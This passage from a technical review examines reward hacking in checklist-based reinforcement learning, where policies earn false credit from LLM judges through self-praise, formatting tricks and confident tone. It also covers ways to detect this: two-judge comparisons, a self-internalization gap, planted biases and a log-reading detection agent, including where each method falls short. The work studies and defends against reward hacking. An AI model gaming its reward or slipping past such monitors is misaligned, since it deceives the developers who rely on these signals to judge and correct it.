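In the same data, dropping half the items at random late in training removed only 20% of the variance in the reward. It would have removed about half if the items had been uncorrelated, so the verdicts overlapped. The paper estimates that dropping blocks would remove about 30%, but it calculated that figure from the leakage instead of measuring it. The same calculation gives about 12% for ordinary dropout, well below the measured 20%, so the 30% and 20% figures are not directly comparable.

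The advantage of dropping items in blocks fits the idea that repeated items keep rewarding a shortcut, but it doesn't establish that correlation drives reward hacking. Dropping blocks also removes more of the signal at once, which adds noise, and noise alone might slow the decline. Dropping random blocks of the same sizes would have separated the two explanations, but none of the training runs did this. Ordinary dropout did worse at 60% than at 50%, which suggests that removing more items is not enough by itself, but there was only one run at each rate.

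Correlation is also unlikely to be the only cause. A policy can exploit a single item without copies. Even with block dropout, the training judge wrongly accepted about a third of the medical items for the largest policy. Dropping items does little against mistakes the judge makes across the whole checklist, because a confident tone earns points on whichever items remain. Repetition more plausibly makes some shortcuts earn more reward and spread faster. A direct test would add copies of generic items to some checklists, keep the judge and policy the same, and measure whether false credit rises faster on those prompts.

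## Detecting reward hacking during training

The training reward rises both when the policy's answers improve and when the policy gets better at earning false credit, so a developer who sees only the reward can't tell which is happening. In the four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score was highest at the final checkpoint or the one before it. This was true even in the two runs with GPT-4o-mini, where the reference panel's score had peaked around the middle of training.

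Testing on new prompts doesn't help detect reward hacking if the same judge grades the answers. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained small policies on problems with known answers and rewarded them for a judge's approval. With one judge, acceptance of answers to held-out problems rose from 57% to 91%, but accuracy on those problems did not measurably improve. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own verdicts about its answers to school maths problems. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was right stayed at about 20%. Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. In a test where the model reasoned step by step, it got 84% right, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy was only about 9 points because there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

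Detecting reward hacking takes a signal that training doesn't optimize. Known answers are the cheapest such signal, but most checklist tasks don't have them. A stronger judge can grade any task but costs much more. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge graded 1,000 medical responses every 20 steps at about 20 times the training judge's price. The paper's figures imply that the training judge graded about 1,000 responses at every step, so the reference judge's checks cost about as much as all of the training judge's grading.

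### Comparing two judges

Suppose a training judge is always 20 points too generous. If the true quality of the responses falls from 30% to 25%, this judge's score falls from 50% to 45%. A fixed bias shifts the whole score curve without changing its direction. The size of the gap between two judges' scores is therefore weak evidence of reward hacking, because one judge may be more lenient. But if the training judge's score rises while the reference judge's score falls on the same responses, at least one judge's errors must have changed as the policy changed.

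A widening gap is weaker evidence of reward hacking than curves that move in opposite directions, because the gap can change while the judge's error rates stay the same. For example, a judge might wrongly accept 15% of unmet items and wrongly reject 23% of met ones, about the rates estimated earlier for GPT-4o-mini in medicine. If the share of items the policy really meets falls from 50% to 40%, this judge's score falls from 46% to 40%, so the gap changes by 4 points. But as long as the error rates are fixed and the judge does better than guessing, its score always falls when the true share falls.

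The comparison doesn't show which judge has changed. The reference judge might have become too harsh on the longer, more heavily formatted responses that appear late in training. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges this and points to the responses themselves, which had turned into templates. Mahmoud and colleagues had a separate check in their medical runs, the HealthBench score, which came from different checklists and a different grader. It peaked within 50 to 100 steps of the panel's score.

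If both judges accept the same trick, both curves rise and the comparison misses it. For example, both the training judge and the reference judge gave high scores to the refusals that Liu, Yu and colleagues found. Using judges from different companies reduces this risk less than one might expect. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on picking the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the averaging formula from the previous section, three such judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. The errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, so adding a weaker judge of a different kind can provide more independent evidence than adding another strong one.

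Other tests also found that judges share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items, when independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all of the confident errors made by a different kind of automated checklist judge.

Training can also push a policy toward these shared errors. Zhou had judges from three model families grade the maths answers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. This panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and, averaged over three runs, 65% afterwards. Zhou did prevent most false acceptances by making the judge commit to its own answer before it used the one it was grading. It then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 72% when it was only told to recompute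 the problem. The same method might suit checklist items that require a particular number or fact, but it has no obvious equivalent for an item like "explains the risks clearly".

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no second judge. Their *self-internalization gap* measures how differently the policy writes when it can and can't see the checklist. At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

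1. Put the checklist in the policy's instructions and tell the policy to follow it without mentioning it.
2. Sample 10 responses to each of 300 held-out prompts.
3. Have the same policy compute the probability of each response twice, once with the checklist in its instructions and once with only the user's prompt.
4. Take the average log-probability per token in each case and subtract:

gap = average log-probability without the checklist − average log-probability with it

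The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote the responses when it could see the checklist. Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the checklist and −0.5 with it, a gap of −0.4. If training raises the first average to −0.6, the gap rises to −0.1, which means the policy has become much more likely to write such responses without seeing the checklist.

This is useful only if the responses written with the checklist are good, and in these experiments they were. When the untrained model could see the checklist, the panel gave its responses in medicine 75%, well above any score that training achieved without the checklist. In the two runs with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's scores for responses written with the checklist stayed between 75% and 83% in medicine and between 65% and 69% in science throughout training. The gap therefore measured the policy's progress toward a fairly stable target.

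In the four main runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score over training was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that rise and then level off tend to correlate highly, so the timing of the peaks is more informative. In every run, the gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap stalled or reversed in the middle of training, and with GPT-OSS-120B it kept rising to the end. Longer responses don't explain this, since responses grew most in the runs where the gap stalled.

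The researchers also tested the gap as a rule for when to stop training, using medical runs with GPT-4o-mini and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Stopping where the gap peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13 points below the best. Stopping where the training reward peaked gave a score 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best. The gap was the better rule in every run, although the losses were small under either rule.

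The gap can't detect faults that are missing from the checklist, because its target is whatever the policy writes when it tries to satisfy that checklist. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept improving until the end, but judges who didn't see the checklist usually preferred the original model's answers. The gap also doesn't identify which items the policy is exploiting. And if a policy learned to use the same trick with and without the checklist in view, the gap could close while quality fell. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out by having the panel grade the responses written with the checklist, which requires some of the panel grading that the method is meant to avoid.

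### Planting a known bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when reward hacking begins, so it is hard to say whether a detector found it in time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by creating the bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

training reward = clean score + α × bonus

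The clean score comes from an ordinary checklist judge. A second judge checks for one chosen feature and gives a bonus of 1 if the response has it and 0 otherwise. The constant α, which is 0.5 in the main experiments, sets the size of the bias. The clean judge may have biases of its own, but when two of the researchers scored a sample of responses by hand, their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

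They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. On each dataset they tested four biases, one per run: particular words or phrases, a rigid format, a warm closing tone, and self-praise. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. It did not appear with the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there and so rarely received the bonus.

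To find when reward hacking begins, Wang and colleagues track the average difference between the training reward and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring responses that contain the shortcut. They smooth both over five steps and find the first step at which both exceed their thresholds. Since any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, they repeat this with 12 pairs, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the difference and from 15% to 30% for the share. They take the most common result as the onset and use the earliest and latest results as a range.

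The table also shows an *odds ratio* from the first 60 steps, before hacking began. This is the odds that a good response has the feature, divided by the odds that a poor one does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good responses. The last column compares the final model with one trained on the clean score alone, using IFBench for VerInstruct and HealthBench for HealthBench.

| Training data | Bias | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | Change in test score |
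|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Words | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | −6.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | −9.6 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | −4.2 |
| HealthBench | Words | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | −3.0 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | −11.3 |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature already tended to accompany good answers. GRPO should produce this pattern because it reinforces any feature that accompanies a high reward, which makes the feature common enough for the bonus to dominate. The clearest contrast is between self-praise and the other features. The smaller differences are less reliable, since the odds ratio for the words bias on HealthBench varied between 0.79 and 0.91 across repeat runs with other values of α.

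Self-praise appeared last on both datasets but lowered the scores most. All three biased VerInstruct models ended below the untrained model's 31.7 on IFBench. On HealthBench, the models with the words and tone biases still finished slightly above the untrained model's 42.8, so a model can exploit its judge and still improve overall. On Arena-Hard, a general chat test, the VerInstruct model that had learned self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the model trained on the clean score, so such a test could miss the problem.

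Hacking began earlier when the bias was larger. With α at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, it began at steps 133, 91 and 70 for the words bias on HealthBench, and at steps 316, 301 and 262 for the format bias on VerInstruct. The size of the bias had much less effect on how quickly hacking then spread. The format shortcut took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% of responses at all three values of α. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably contributes to this, because when responses in a group differ mainly in the bonus, the size of the bonus barely changes their advantages. The policy's abilities also matter. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the rigid format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Reducing a judge's bias may therefore delay reward hacking without preventing it.

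### An agent that reads the training log

Wang and colleagues then used the six hacked runs to test detectors. Their detection agent is a language model with tools for reading responses, computing statistics and running Python code. It receives the prompts, responses, checklists and training rewards from every step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It typically compares early and late responses, guesses what the shortcut is, measures how often it appears at steps in between, and narrows down when it began to spread.

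The table compares it with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that reads three examples, including the policy's reasoning, from each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

| Detector | Average distance from the onset | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 20 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 33 steps | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 45 steps | 0 of 6 |
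| Simple monitor, Qwen3.5-plus | 72 steps, in the runs it detected | 3 of 6 |

Most of the agent's error came from the format run, where it was 82 steps late but still inside the range. The agent cost about $0.05 per run. Also giving the simple monitor the training rewards didn't reduce the number of runs it missed.

These figures don't show that the agent could reliably flag reward hacking during training. Wang and colleagues tested it only on runs with reward hacking, so its rate of false alarms is unknown, although they could have measured it on their clean runs and the two biased runs without hacking. The agent also read each log after training had finished, when the shortcut was already obvious in the last responses. During training, it would have had to recognize the shortcut while it was still rare. Even when the agent identified nearly the right step, it sometimes misidentified the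 shortcut. On the HealthBench run with the tone bias, it was 7 steps late and attributed the hacking to padding with comments about the answer. The planted biases also leave visible traces in the text, while a response that earns false credit by meeting only part of a checklist item may look ordinary.

### Monitoring item by item

An overall score can hide which checklist items the policy is exploiting. Most items belong to a single prompt, and each prompt comes up only once or twice in a 600-step run like those in *Rubric Dropout*, so a developer can't track individual items over time. The developer can instead grade a fixed set of held-out prompts at regular intervals and group their items by type, such as disclaimers, headings, comparisons and specific facts.

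The most useful figures for each type of item are the shares that the training judge and the reference judge accept. A type is suspect if the training judge's share keeps rising and the reference judge's doesn't. At step 600 of the medical run without dropout, the training judge accepted 87.7% of items and the reference judge 48.7%. Only 2.5% of items were accepted by the reference judge but rejected by the training judge. The average over all items hides large differences between types. On the science test, the reference judge accepted more than half of the items asking for an example but only 0.5% of those asking for a citation.

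Saturated items also need checking, because the judge may be answering yes to every response whether or not it meets the item. Rescoring a few of those responses with the reference judge would show whether they do.

*RAR²* asks the training judge for repeated verdicts on the same response. This shows whether the judge's answers are stable, but not whether they are right. It also requires at least twice as many verdicts, and some judges' verdicts vary little. When Yazdani and colleagues collected three verdicts on each item, only 1.27% differed from the majority.

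Some warning signs take almost no effort to track, including response length, the share of responses that reach the length limit, and phrases or headings that recur across unrelated prompts. *Rubric Dropout* also tracked *entropy*, which measures how varied the policy's choices of next word are. Between steps 300 and 600 in science, entropy averaged 0.295 without dropout and 0.347 with it. None of these signs proves reward hacking, since good training can also make responses longer or more uniform. When one of these signs changes, the developer can read responses from before, during and after the change, remove the suspect phrase from some of them, and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

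Faults that no item covers require a different check, such as having judges who don't see the checklist compare the policy's answers with the original model's in a blind test. For mistakes that all the judges may share, Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples. In training, these could be human verdicts on the policy's recent responses, since its early responses won't contain tricks it learned later. With 200 items that the training judge accepted, a false-credit rate of 40% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A rise to 60% would be noticeable, but a rise to 45% would be hard to distinguish from chance.
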